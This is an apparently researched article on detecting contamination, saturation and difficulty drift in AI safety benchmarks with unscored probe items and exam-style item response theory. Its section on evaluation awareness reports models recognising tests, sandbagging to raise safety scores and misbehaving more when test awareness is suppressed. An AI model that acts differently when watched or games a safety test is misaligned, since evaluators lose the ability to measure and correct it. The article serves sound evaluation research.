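# Unscored probe items in AI safety evaluations as a check on difficulty drift and contamination

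## Probe items and the measurement of difficulty

In an AI safety evaluation, an evaluator sends a model a set of prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, and counts the responses that satisfy a scoring rule. A probe item is a new prompt that the evaluator mixes in with the scored ones but leaves out of the count.

Suppose a safety test of 200 scored prompts has been in use for a year. The evaluator writes 20 new prompts of the same kind, scatters them through the test and gives all 220 to the next model. Only the original 200 count towards the reported score. The new prompts are unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. If it does far better on the old prompts than on the new ones, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the old ones leaked into the training data. The evaluator would also like to know whether the 200 prompts have become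 too easy to separate current models, and whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. It is unclear how much 20 unscored prompts can reveal about these problems. Exam boards have long hidden unscored questions in tests for people, but no developer or evaluator appears to have published a safety evaluation of a frontier model that uses the whole procedure.

### Why a pass rate is not enough

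Suppose last year's model passed 150 of the 200 prompts and this year's passes 170. If the evaluator replaced some prompts in between, the rise could come from a safer model or from an easier test. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) describes the same problem in human testing. The average score on a 40-question test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, but the two groups of students took different versions. The rise could come from better students, easier questions, or both. Reusing the same questions creates another problem, since students who have already seen them may score higher for that reason alone.

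Test builders get around this with anchor items, which they keep unchanged from one administration to the next. In another of Kolen's examples, group A averages 72 on one 100-question version and group B averages 77 on another. On the 20 questions that appear in both, A gets 65% right and B gets 75%. B leads by ten points on identical questions but by only five on the full versions, which suggests that B took the harder version. Kolen calls this a considerable oversimplification, and the method works only if the anchors are representative of the whole test. He shows two groups that would both average 75% on the full test but score 72.5% and 77.5% on an unrepresentative set of anchors. Probe items can mislead in the same way. If the 20 new prompts lean towards hacking and the 200 old ones towards weapons, a gap between their scores may reflect only the difference in topic.

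An AI evaluator has one advantage over an exam board, which is that the same model can answer old and new prompts in one session, each in a fresh conversation, without getting tired or practised. Differences between groups of test-takers therefore don't affect the comparison, and the evaluator only has to explain why one set of prompts was easier than the other.

### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that explain each answer by a property of the test-taker and properties of the item. An item is one question, prompt or task together with its scoring rule. The version most common in work on AI safety tests is the two-parameter logistic model:

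P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(pass) is the probability that a given model passes a given item. θ (theta) is the model's ability, its position on the trait that the test measures. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale and equals the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply P(pass) rises with ability around that point.

For an item with a = 1 and b = 1, the exponent is zero for a model at θ = 1, so the probability is 0.50. At θ = 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the item's discrimination were 2, the same increase in ability would raise the probability to 0.88.

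*Models*, a chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab in a textbook on AI measurement, points out that the zero and the unit of this scale are conventions. Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 1 to every model's θ and every item's b changes no predicted probability. "All the models became safer" and "all the items became easier" therefore fit the same answers equally well. This is the algebraic form of Kolen's 27-to-30 problem, and anchor items solve it only if their difficulty has not changed.

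Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The meaning of a pass depends on the benchmark. On the harmful-request benchmarks, such as HarmBench, it generally means a refusal. On TruthfulQA it means a truthful answer, and on OR-Bench-Hard it means answering a harmless request that looks harmful. A model that refused everything would get full marks on HarmBench and none on OR-Bench-Hard.

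"Ability" is an awkward word for a trait like that. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. More capability never hurts on a task that calls for it, but more of a propensity can. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, where a system can choose badly by being either reckless or too averse to risk. Their model gives each item a lower and an upper limit and multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, which leaves a band of θ in which the system succeeds. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model. The two-parameter model therefore suits a safety benchmark on which more of the trait always earns more passes,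 even where a user would find that much caution useless. θ is still called "ability", but on a safety test it stands for a tendency to respond safely, as defined by that test's scoring rule.

Items also differ in how useful they are for estimating a model's ability. Fisher information measures this. In the two-parameter model it equals a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a pass, so it is highest when the outcome is hard to predict and the item separates models sharply. For the item above, information is 0.25 at θ = 1 and about 0.20 at θ = 2. At θ = 5, the model passes 98% of the time and information falls below 0.02.

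Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With 200 items like this one, the standard error would be about 0.14 for a model at θ = 1 but about 0.53 for a model at θ = 5, even though the latter would pass nearly all of them.

### Calibration and drift

Calibration means estimating a and b from actual answers. The data come in what Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and a result in each cell. A fitting procedure then finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the whole table most probable.

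Calibrating a probe item requires results from models of differing ability, preferably many, because one model's results cannot separate the item's difficulty, b, from its discrimination, a. Suppose the scored items put a model at θ = 1, and the evaluator gives it one new prompt 100 times and counts 73 passes. (An exam board cannot repeat a question this way because people remember it, but a language model that keeps no memory between conversations can take the same item repeatedly.) The 73 passes imply that a(θ − b) is about 1, which fits both an item with a = 1 and b = 0 and an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5. A second model at θ = 2 would separate the two cases, since it should pass the first item about 88 times in 100 and the second about 95.

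Small samples limit the calibration of AI test items. Human calibrations typically draw on thousands of test-takers, whereas 192 models is a large sample by AI standards. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half, and checked them in the other. Those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised the figure to 68%. The procedure cannot use an item that every model passes or every model fails, because its difficulty could lie anywhere beyond the range of the models tested. After the team dropped such items and the unanswered ones, 5,067 of 5,255 remained.

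Item drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination that remains after allowing for changes in ability. If the item's difficulty drifts from b = 1 to b = −1, a model with ability θ = 1 will pass it 88% of the time instead of 50%, even though the model's general tendency to respond safely has not changed. The estimate of drift depends on what the evaluator assumes has stayed constant. If all the old items leaked together, including the anchors, the leak would look like a rise in ability.

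### Contamination, saturation and evaluation awareness

A rising score can mislead in several ways, and they leave different traces in the data.

Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items, answers or close copies before the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* distinguishes direct contamination, an exact match between training and test items, from indirect contamination through paraphrases and derivatives. In both cases, the model's answers depend partly on memory as well as on the trait the evaluator set out to measure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes contamination in a coding benchmark of 500 problems. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the task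 for some problems.

The correct response on a safety test is often obvious, because it is to refuse, but information can still leak about which prompts are test prompts and how evaluators score them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found something similar with four standard questionnaires on personality, values and morality. The 21 models it examined could generally identify which trait each item measures and how the scoring works.

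A benchmark can saturate without its items leaking. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the loss of reliable power to distinguish the top models when their scores are close to the highest level yet observed on the benchmark. If the top models are indistinguishable but well short of that level, it calls this stagnation. The multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU is a familiar case of saturation. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models have scored above 90 on it, and the developers of newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score (they may have other reasons for leaving it out). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. In the two-parameter model, saturation means that θ has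 moved far above b for every model of interest, which can happen without any drift in the items.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic chose not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a set of scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often stated that it was in a test. Simon Willison's blog quotes this explanation from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies its release. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in some cases more likely to misbehave when its awareness of being tested was artificially suppressed.

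Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the subject unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

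Sandbagging means deliberately misrepresenting ability or behaviour on a test. On a capability test, this usually means underperforming. On a safety test, the misrepresentation that matters most tends to raise the score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling a model that it was under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. A model that recognises a test can sandbag, but it may also answer as it always does.

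Contamination of the 200 old prompts should raise the pass rate on those prompts but not on the 20 new probe items, creating a gap between the two. Saturation raises both pass rates, provided the new prompts are no harder than the old. Evaluation awareness probably raises both as well, because the new prompts are in the same test and resemble the old ones. A gap is therefore mainly a sign of contamination, and the absence of a gap does little to rule out saturation or evaluation awareness.

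In research on evaluation awareness, "probe" usually means a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference in average internal activity between the two sets of prompts gives a direction, and the classifier scores new prompts along it. This kind of probe requires access to the model's internals, whereas using a probe item only requires sending a prompt and scoring the response.

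### What "uncalibrated" means

A probe item is uncalibrated on first use, meaning that nobody has yet estimated its difficulty or discrimination. Suppose the new model passes 180 of the 200 old prompts (90%) and 13 of the 20 new ones (65%). That gap would appear if the old prompts had leaked or if the author happened to write harder new ones, and we can't tell which from a single model's answers.

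The evaluator can check whether the new prompts are harder by giving the same 220 prompts to an older model whose training ended before anyone published the 200. Suppose the older model passes 120 of the 200, or 60%. Assume for simplicity that a = 1 throughout and that all prompts within a set are equally difficult. If the new prompts are harder by 1.6 units, the difference between pass rates of 90% and 65% on the measurement model's scale, the older model should pass about 5 of the 20. If it passes 12, the new prompts are no harder than the old ones for a model that could not have seen either set, and the gap is specific to the new model. With only 20 prompts, the pass rate has a standard error of around 11 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 5 passes from 12 but not 5 from 8.

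The comparison also assumes that the new prompts have not appeared before, which a recent date does not guarantee. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the first problem of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, appeared word for word, with a worked solution, in a dataset released in 2024. Every model that the study checked on this problem answered it correctly.

Predicting an item's difficulty from its text would save the trouble of trying it out first. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do something similar by having a language model rate each item against a written rubric. Such predictions have a mixed record on exam questions for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes how language models that take a test in place of students can get much of the order from easy to hard right, but misjudge the overall difficulty and understate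 how much it varies between questions. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) recommends language models for sorting candidate questions but judges them not yet reliable for estimating difficulty itself. Neither result concerns what is difficult for a language model on a safety test, where there is even less evidence. For now, evaluators have to try a new prompt on models to learn how hard it is, much as exam boards try out new questions on candidates.

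## How exams use unscored questions

Exam boards include unscored questions mainly to maintain their supply of scored ones. Before a new question can count towards a result, the board needs to know how hard it is, so it tries the question on real candidates. These questions, called pretest or field-test items, work like the probe items described above but serve a different purpose. Exam boards use old questions they trust to measure new ones, whereas the AI evaluator in the opening example uses new prompts to check old ones that may be unreliable. Exam practice therefore offers a well-developed method for calibrating new items but less guidance on detecting old ones that have leaked.

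### Unscored questions in current exams

The digital SAT, an American college admission test, has a reading and writing section and a maths section, each divided into two modules. Under College Board's *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022), every module includes two pretest questions. The reading and writing modules have 25 scored questions each and the maths modules have 20, so a student answers 98 questions in all, 8 of which do not count. (Students who need a paper or non-adaptive version get no pretest questions.)

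The rival ACT has a larger unscored share. According to ACT, a fifth of the 50 questions in its new English test are unscored. ACT used to try out unscored items in a separate extra test, but it announced in its *K12 Webinar Series FAQ* that it would mix them in with the scored ones.

The NCLEX, a licensing exam for nurses, is adaptive. After each answer the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks the next item to suit. Kingsbury (2005), in *The impact of differing field-testing procedures on the accuracy of item calibrations*, modelled the version for registered nurses as 60 scored items and 15 pretest items. According to NCSBN's *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026), today's exam has between 85 and 150 items and still includes pretest items, though the bulletin does not give their number. (NCSBN is the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which develops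 the exam.)

Candidates do not know which questions are unscored. Priscilla Rodriguez, a senior vice president at College Board, told educators in 2024 that SAT pretest items can appear anywhere in the test. "If students knew which ones they were, they wouldn't take them seriously," she said, according to College Board's *Your Commonly Asked Digital SAT Questions*.

Low effort on unscored questions would systematically make them look harder than they are. Suppose 70% of students would get a four-option question right if they tried, but a fifth of all students recognise it as unscored and guess. The pass rate in the tryout would then be 61% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 25%). Once the question counted and everyone tried, the pass rate would rise to 70%. This rise could be mistaken for a leak, because contamination also makes a question seem to get easier. In explaining why it hides the questions, College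 Board does not estimate how much effort students would withhold, so the size of this error in practice is unclear.

The problem differs for language models, which may detect that they are being tested but have no obvious way to tell scored prompts from unscored ones.

### The life of an item

Nursing instructors write the items for the NCLEX, and a panel of practising nurses checks that each one is accurate and reflects what newly qualified nurses do. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated process for Duolingo's English test, which runs continuously. Experts specify what they need, software drafts the items, and automatic checks screen them for length, grammar and spelling. People then review the remaining items twice, first for quality and factual accuracy and then for fairness and bias.

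An item that passes review goes into live tests unscored. On the NCLEX, answers to these pretest items don't count toward the estimate of a candidate's ability or the decision on whether the candidate has passed. Once enough answers have come in, statisticians calibrate the item and compare the results with the board's standards. College Board wants items of suitable difficulty that clearly separate stronger students from weaker ones. It also checks for differential item functioning (DIF), where an item is harder for one group than for another group of the same ability. The test developers discard a question that fails or revise it and pretest it again.

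The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) surveys what American school students know, and NCES's *NAEP Pre-Tests* describes some simple checks that its staff run on new items. They look at the percentage of students who answer correctly, the percentage who choose each wrong option, and the correlation between success on the item and the total score on the block of items around it. If the correlation is low, the test developers recheck the wording of the answer options, including the one marked correct. The same statistic would be useful on a safety test, because a prompt that otherwise safe models keep failing might have a faulty scoring rule.

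Accepted items become scored items. For the SAT, software assembles them into modules that meet targets for content and difficulty. The NCLEX computer selects items one at a time, aiming for those the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, which requires difficulty estimates made in advance. NAEP statisticians use field-test estimates as provisional starting values when they recalibrate the items on data from the real assessment.

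From then on the board monitors the item. College Board's plan for the SAT includes reviews of score trends and separate analyses of test security, though in 2022 it had not yet settled the procedures for the security analyses. The board eventually retires the item, when it becomes obsolete or too many people have seen it. At Duolingo, human experts make that decision.

### A separate section or scattered items

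A board can put its new, unscored items in a separate section or scatter them among the scored ones. A separate section is simple to assemble and keeps the new items from disturbing the scored ones, but candidates who work out that it does not count can save their effort for the other sections. ACT put its unscored items in a separate extra test, given only in its national market, until it decided to scatter them in varying positions.

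College Board made a similar change. It pretested the first digital SAT questions in special studies and planned to embed later ones in the live test. *A Comparative Study of Online Pretest Item Calibration/Scaling Methods in CAT* (Ban, Hanson and colleagues, 2000) gives several reasons to prefer live testing. Volunteers in a special study may be less motivated than real candidates and may not represent them, and an item may not be as hard on a computer as it was on paper, or may be harder. NAEP often includes new material in the regular assessment but sometimes tests it in separate sessions, partly to avoid disrupting the regular assessment.

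An unscored question's position in a test can affect how hard it seems. Some students run out of time before they reach the last questions, so NCES tracks the percentage of students who fail to reach each item. If a board always tried out new questions at the end of a test and later moved them to the front, the questions could seem to get easier even if none had leaked. Varying their positions spreads this effect out. In Kingsbury's simulation, the pretest items appeared at random points, except that none were among the first ten items and no more than two came in a row.

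Neighbouring questions can matter too, since one may give away the answer to another. College Board cites this as a reason for using only standalone questions on the digital SAT. Kingsbury notes that if the assumptions of IRT hold, an item's parameters are the same wherever it appears, but the estimates still vary with the sample of candidates and the surrounding items. An AI evaluator can avoid most order and context effects by putting each prompt in a fresh conversation. These effects become a concern again if the test consists of long conversations or tasks in which earlier steps affect later ones.

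### Putting new items on the old scale

The zero and unit of a difficulty scale are conventions, so each new batch of answers gives difficulties on its own scale. To compare new items with old ones, an exam board has to convert the new difficulties to the scale of its item bank, the stock of questions it has already calibrated. There are two common ways to do this.

Separate calibration with linking fits the model to the new data from scratch, including the answers to old items. Each old item then has two difficulties, one from the bank and one from the new run. The statistician finds the stretch, A, and the shift, B, that best bring the new values into line with the bank's, and applies them to the new items:

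b(bank) = A × b(new run) + B

a(bank) = a(new run) / A

Suppose the old items' difficulties have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in the bank, but a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the new run. Matching the means and standard deviations gives A = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and B = 0.5. A new item estimated at a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the new run therefore has a = 0.8 and b = 1.0 on the bank's scale.

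Fixed-parameter calibration puts new items on the bank's scale in one step. The statistician holds the old items' parameters at their bank values and estimates only those of the new items.

The choice between fixed-parameter and separate calibration matters when an old item has leaked. Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the item's difficulty at its old value, so the extra passes raise the ability estimates and make the new items look harder than they are. Separate calibration estimates the leaked item's difficulty again, and the new estimate will stand out from the bank value as long as most of the other old items have stayed the same. Separate calibration is therefore more useful to an evaluator who suspects that old items have changed in difficulty.

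Karatoprak Ersen and Lee (2023), in *Pretest Item Calibration in Computerized Multistage Adaptive Testing*, compared separate calibration with fixed-parameter calibration on a test in which every candidate takes the same first module and then one of three second modules. The SAT has the same structure but with two second modules. They put the pretest items in a separate module in one design and spread them across the scored modules in the other. They also varied the module length, the sample size and the distribution of ability among candidates. Separate calibration recovered the items' parameters better in every condition.

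Each method had three versions, which differed in how they used the scored items. The first linked the new items to the bank through only the scored items in the first module. The second used the same links but also re-estimated the scored items in the second modules. The third linked through the scored items in all the modules and gave the best results, which suggests that a board should use all the trustworthy old items it has.

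An earlier simulation by Ban and colleagues supported holding the old items fixed. Each simulated candidate took a fully adaptive test with 30 scored items, drawn from a bank of 520, plus 10 pretest items. The study compared five methods of online calibration (calibration from answers collected during live testing) with 300, 1,000 and 3,000 candidates. The most accurate method kept the old items at their bank values and re-estimated the new ones repeatedly until the results settled. Its typical error in the predicted chance of a correct answer, calculated as the square root of the study's error measure, was about 3.5 percentage points with 300 candidates, 2.1 with 1,000 and 1.3 with 3,000.

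The least accurate method estimated each candidate's ability from the scored items, treated the estimate as exact and fitted the new items to it. Its typical error with 3,000 candidates was 2.2 points, slightly worse than the best method's with 1,000. Larger samples reduced the random part of the error but hardly changed the systematic part. An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake by estimating each model's ability from its score on old prompts, then using that estimate as if it were exact to calculate the difficulty of new prompts. A longer test would reduce the resulting error by measuring ability more precisely.

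These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ban and colleagues did not test full separate calibration, which is difficult in a fully adaptive test because each candidate sees a different small part of the bank. One of their five methods did re-estimate the old items, within very tight limits, and the software often failed with 300 or 1,000 candidates because there were too few answers per item. In the design that Karatoprak Ersen and Lee studied, everyone takes the first module, so its items get plenty of answers. An AI evaluation can give every item to every model, so no answers are missing, but each item gets few answers because there are few models.

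Ban and colleagues warn that a few bad new items could distort the calibration of the rest, because the method that performed best in their study estimates ability from answers to both new and old items. Their simulated pretest items were good ones, taken from real ACT tests. The warning also applies to untested safety prompts.

### How many answers calibration needs

The number of answers an exam board collects per question depends on what it wants to learn. As of 2011, about 500 students answered each new item in most NAEP pilot tests, enough for simple statistics such as the percentage correct. Since 2009, the pilots for reading and maths in grades 4 and 8 had used at least 1,500. In field tests, which NAEP uses to calibrate items, about 2,000 students took each block of items.

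The NCLEX needed fewer answers, collecting 400 per item in 2005 after a recent cut from 500. This was partly because it used a simpler model in which all items have the same discrimination, so only the difficulty had to be estimated. Kingsbury simulated the cut and found that the estimated difficulty missed the true value by an average of about 0.10 units with 500 answers and 0.11 with 400. An error of 0.11 would change a predicted pass rate of 50% by less than 3 percentage points.

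Answers give more information about an item's difficulty when the candidate's ability is close to it. For an item with a = 1, a candidate three units above its difficulty contributes less than a fifth as much Fisher information as a candidate level with it. Assigning items at random therefore wastes many answers. In an adaptive test, it can also unsettle candidates by suddenly giving them a question far too hard for them, and they might guess that it doesn't count.

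Kingsbury tested a form of adaptive assignment, in which experts guess the difficulty of each new item and the computer gives it to candidates near that level. The benefit depended on the quality of the guesses:

| Correlation between guessed and true difficulty | Average error, 400 random answers | Average error, 400 targeted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| 0.40 | 0.108 | 0.110 |
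| 0.60 | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| 0.80 | 0.116 | 0.079 |

Error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so random assignment would need more than twice as many answers to match the improvement in the last row. At a correlation of 0.60, 500 randomly assigned answers gave an average error of 0.098, and 400 targeted answers gave a slightly lower one. Kingsbury concludes that targeting should help when the correlation is 0.40 or more, but the figures for the two methods are almost the same at 0.40.

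A board can also start without expert guesses, update its estimate of the item's difficulty after every answer, and use that estimate to choose the next candidates. If it also wants to estimate discrimination, it needs candidates of differing ability, not only those whose ability matches the item's difficulty. An AI evaluator gains less from these methods because so few models are available that it will usually want to run every item on all of them.

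Kingsbury also simulated an early-stopping rule, recalibrating each item after every 25 answers and stopping once two successive estimates differed by less than 0.005. This took only about 260 answers per item, but the average error rose to about 0.15 when assignment was random. The rule probably stopped too soon because successive estimates share about nine-tenths of their data at that point and can agree closely while both are wrong. An evaluator who keeps re-running a new prompt on the same few models until its estimated difficulty stops changing would have a similar problem.

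Every answer takes some of the candidate's time and shows the item to one more person. Kingsbury notes that an item seen by fewer people during its tryout will have a longer useful life.

### Monitoring an item bank

Boards limit each item's exposure by drawing on a large bank. AQuAP, the system that von Davier and colleagues describe, includes a dashboard where Duolingo's staff can track the size of the bank and the age, difficulty and use of its items. One of its central measures is effective bank size, which is the number of items of a given type in the bank divided by the number in one test session. A bank of 400 items with 10 in each session has an effective size of 40. Von Davier and colleagues recommend an effective size of at least 20 for a high-stakes test.

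That figure is too generous if some items appear much more often than others, as they do in an adaptive test. The team therefore proposes multiplying it by a measure of how evenly the test uses the bank:

evenness = exp(H) / n

Here n is the number of items and H is the Shannon entropy of their shares of use, which is largest when all the shares are equal. If the test uses only 100 of the 400 items, and uses those equally, exp(H) is 100 and evenness is 0.25. The adjusted bank size is then 40 × 0.25 = 10, the same as for a bank of only those 100 items.

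An item bank can have a high average and still contain a few overused items, so von Davier and colleagues also look at the most exposed item in the bank. They cite a common ceiling of about 0.20 for high-stakes tests, so no more than one candidate in five should see any given item. A related measure identifies items that are overexposed at one level of ability, since an adaptive test may show an item to few candidates overall but to most of those whose ability is close to its difficulty.

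A fixed safety test does about as badly as possible on these measures. If every model gets the same 200 prompts, the effective bank size is 1 and every prompt has an exposure of 1.00, five times the ceiling. To reach an effective size of 20, the evaluator would need a bank of 4,000 prompts and would have to give each model a different selection. Comparisons between models would then depend on calibration, because the models would no longer take the same test.

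Exposure measures the opportunity for a leak. Detecting an actual leak requires tracking each item's difficulty, and AQuAP is less developed in this area. Von Davier and colleagues suggest watching for changes in difficulty and response time, and mention CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations until the total crosses a limit. Automated drift detection is still a planned feature. They describe how the system works but don't report how often it catches a leaked item, so their account is better evidence of what a large testing programme monitors than of how well the monitoring works.

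All of this depends on having many candidates. An exam board that needs 400 answers to calibrate one item can get them without showing the item to most test-takers. An evaluator with the 192 models of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could get answers from at most 192 different models, and repeated runs of the same few models are no substitute.

Exams are also easier to protect because people remember only part of a test and boards can limit their chances to use what they remember. NCLEX candidates must wait at least 45 days between attempts, and the computer excludes any item a repeat candidate has already seen. A waiting period would not protect an AI evaluation if a developer added its prompts to the training data of later models.

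Finally, boards control how questions reach candidates. NCLEX candidates leave their belongings outside the testing room and scan their palms before and after breaks. The SAT software shows one question at a time, which makes copying harder. It also gives each student a different version of the test, so a copied version is less useful. An evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the prompts to the organisation that trains the model and rely on it not to keep them.

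## What a drift statistic can identify

An evaluator who suspects that some of the 200 old prompts have leaked could recalibrate them on recent models and look for prompts whose difficulty has fallen. This measures drift only relative to other items, because the zero of the difficulty scale is a convention and the models' answers determine only differences in difficulty between items. The evaluator therefore has to decide which items have kept the same difficulty.

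### Which items moved?

*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) illustrates the problem with an invented three-item arithmetic test, taken by pupils at the end of primary school and at the start of secondary school. It uses the Rasch model, the two-parameter model with a = 1 for every item. Item 1 (365 − 277) is 0.5 units easier than item 2 for the primary pupils, but 1 unit harder than item 2 for the secondary pupils. The difference in difficulty between items 2 and 3 is the same for both groups.

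Either item 1 became harder by 1.5 units or items 2 and 3 both became easier by 1.5, and both explanations fit the answers equally well. Someone who expects only a minority of items to drift would use items 2 and 3 as anchors. Someone who knows the curriculum might choose item 1, because it is the only one that both groups should find easy. The choice matters because, at one possible pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass under the first explanation and about 10% under the second.

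Bechger and his co-authors therefore test pairs of items rather than single items, and look for clusters in which the differences in difficulty between items stay the same across groups. They tried this on a 15-item scale from an intelligence test, which 424 twelve-year-olds took on a computer and 572 took on paper. The items looked identical in both versions, yet about 22% of the comparisons between pairs were significant at the 5% level, and the items seemed to fall into three clusters. Changing how a test is delivered can evidently change the relative difficulty of its items even when none have leaked. A new system prompt or answer format might do the same to a safety test.

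Suppose the 200 old prompts leaked and became easier by equal amounts, while the 20 new ones did not. From the answers, the evaluator could tell that two clusters had moved apart, but not which one had moved. The publication history settles that, since only the old prompts could have leaked. If all 220 prompts shifted by the same amount, they would form one cluster and the statistic would detect no drift.

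### Drift detectors and their reference points

The most direct detector compares an item's difficulty in two calibrations. The psychometrician Frederic Lord proposed dividing the difference by its standard error:

z = (b_old − b_new) / √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

A stable item has roughly a one in 40 chance of a z above 2. Half of the models at θ = 1 pass an item with a = 1 and difficulty b = 1. Suppose 80% of the models at θ = 1 pass it in a later calibration. When a = 1, the logarithm of the odds of a pass, called the logit, equals θ − b. The logit is 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%, so the item's difficulty has fallen by 1.39, from 1 to −0.39.

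If the abilities are known, the squared standard error of each difficulty estimate is 1/(nP(1 − P)), where n is the number of models and P is the probability of a pass. If P rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and each calibration has 20 models, the squared standard error is 0.20 for the old estimate and 0.31 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is then 0.72, and z is about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With 200 models in each calibration, z would be about 6.1.

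Lord's test requires both difficulties to be on one scale, so the evaluator must first link the calibrations through items believed to be stable. Even a real change in relative difficulty may not come from a leak. Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, studied ten years of data from the College Board's physics test. They found that item difficulties drifted in directions that depended on content, as American schools changed what they emphasised in physics, but they found no drift in discrimination. By analogy, a developer that trains a model heavily against hacking requests could make hacking prompts easier relative to the rest of a safety test, even if it had never seen the test.

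The robust z, which Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items in Item Response Theory*, describe, avoids choosing stable items in advance. It compares each item's change, d = b_old − b_new, with the median change:

robust z = (d − median of d) / (0.74 × interquartile range of d)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values, and multiplying it by 0.74 gives roughly the standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve. A few extreme items hardly affect the median or the interquartile range, but a large leak affects both. If 30% of the items each become easier by 1.39 and the rest do not move, the median change is still 0, but the interquartile range is 1.39. Every leaked item then has a robust z of 1/0.74, or 1.35, which is too low to flag. If 60% leak, the median moves to 1.39 and the stable items appear to have become harder.

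The method also raises false alarms. *Finding Stability Detecting Unstable Item Parameters in IRT Equating* (2022), a report from ACT, cites simulations in which the method's false-alarm rate was 9% to 12%. In another comparison it cites, the robust z flagged too many items, while simple differences in a or b sometimes missed real changes. In a third, four methods flagged different items, and the choice of method noticeably changed students' scores.

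Software that centres item difficulties on their average has a similar weakness. Stahl and Muckle (2007), in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, examined a statistic whose values must sum to zero across the test, so if some items become easier, the others appear to become harder. If the difficulties of half the items fell by 1.39, the statistic would show those items falling by about 0.7 and the unchanged half rising by about 0.7. Stahl and Muckle simulated 81 combinations of test length, sample size and type of drift. The false movement in unchanged items was large enough to look significant only when half the items had drifted, a situation they compare to a serious security breach. It disappeared when equal numbers of items drifted in each direction, but adding test-takers did not reduce it.

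The Mantel-Haenszel method uses the total score as its reference point. According to Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing company, uses this method to detect DIF. They distinguish DIF from impact, which is a difference in performance between groups that may simply reflect a difference in ability. To separate the two, the method compares only test-takers with similar total scores. For each score group k, the statistician counts the new models that pass the item (A) and fail it (B), the old models that pass (C) and fail (D), and all the models together (N). The combined odds ratio is:

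α = Σ(A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ(B_k C_k / N_k)

In the running example, 16 of 20 new models and 10 of 20 old ones pass. If all 40 are in one score group, α is (16 × 10)/(4 × 10) = 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.39 logits, the same as before.

ETS sorts items into three categories by the size and certainty of the difference. *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!* gives the cut-offs in logits. Category B (slight to moderate) starts at 0.43 and requires a difference of more than about two standard errors. Category C (moderate to large) starts at 0.64 and requires a difference greater than 0.43 plus two standard errors. Everything else is in category A (negligible). With 20 old and 20 new models, two standard errors come to 1.43, which is more than the example item's fall of 1.39, so the item would be in category A. With 200 of each, it would be in category C.

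Leaks also distort the matching, much as they do fixed-parameter calibration. They raise a contaminated model's total score, so leaked items show less drift than they should and clean items appear to have become harder.

### Watching an item over time

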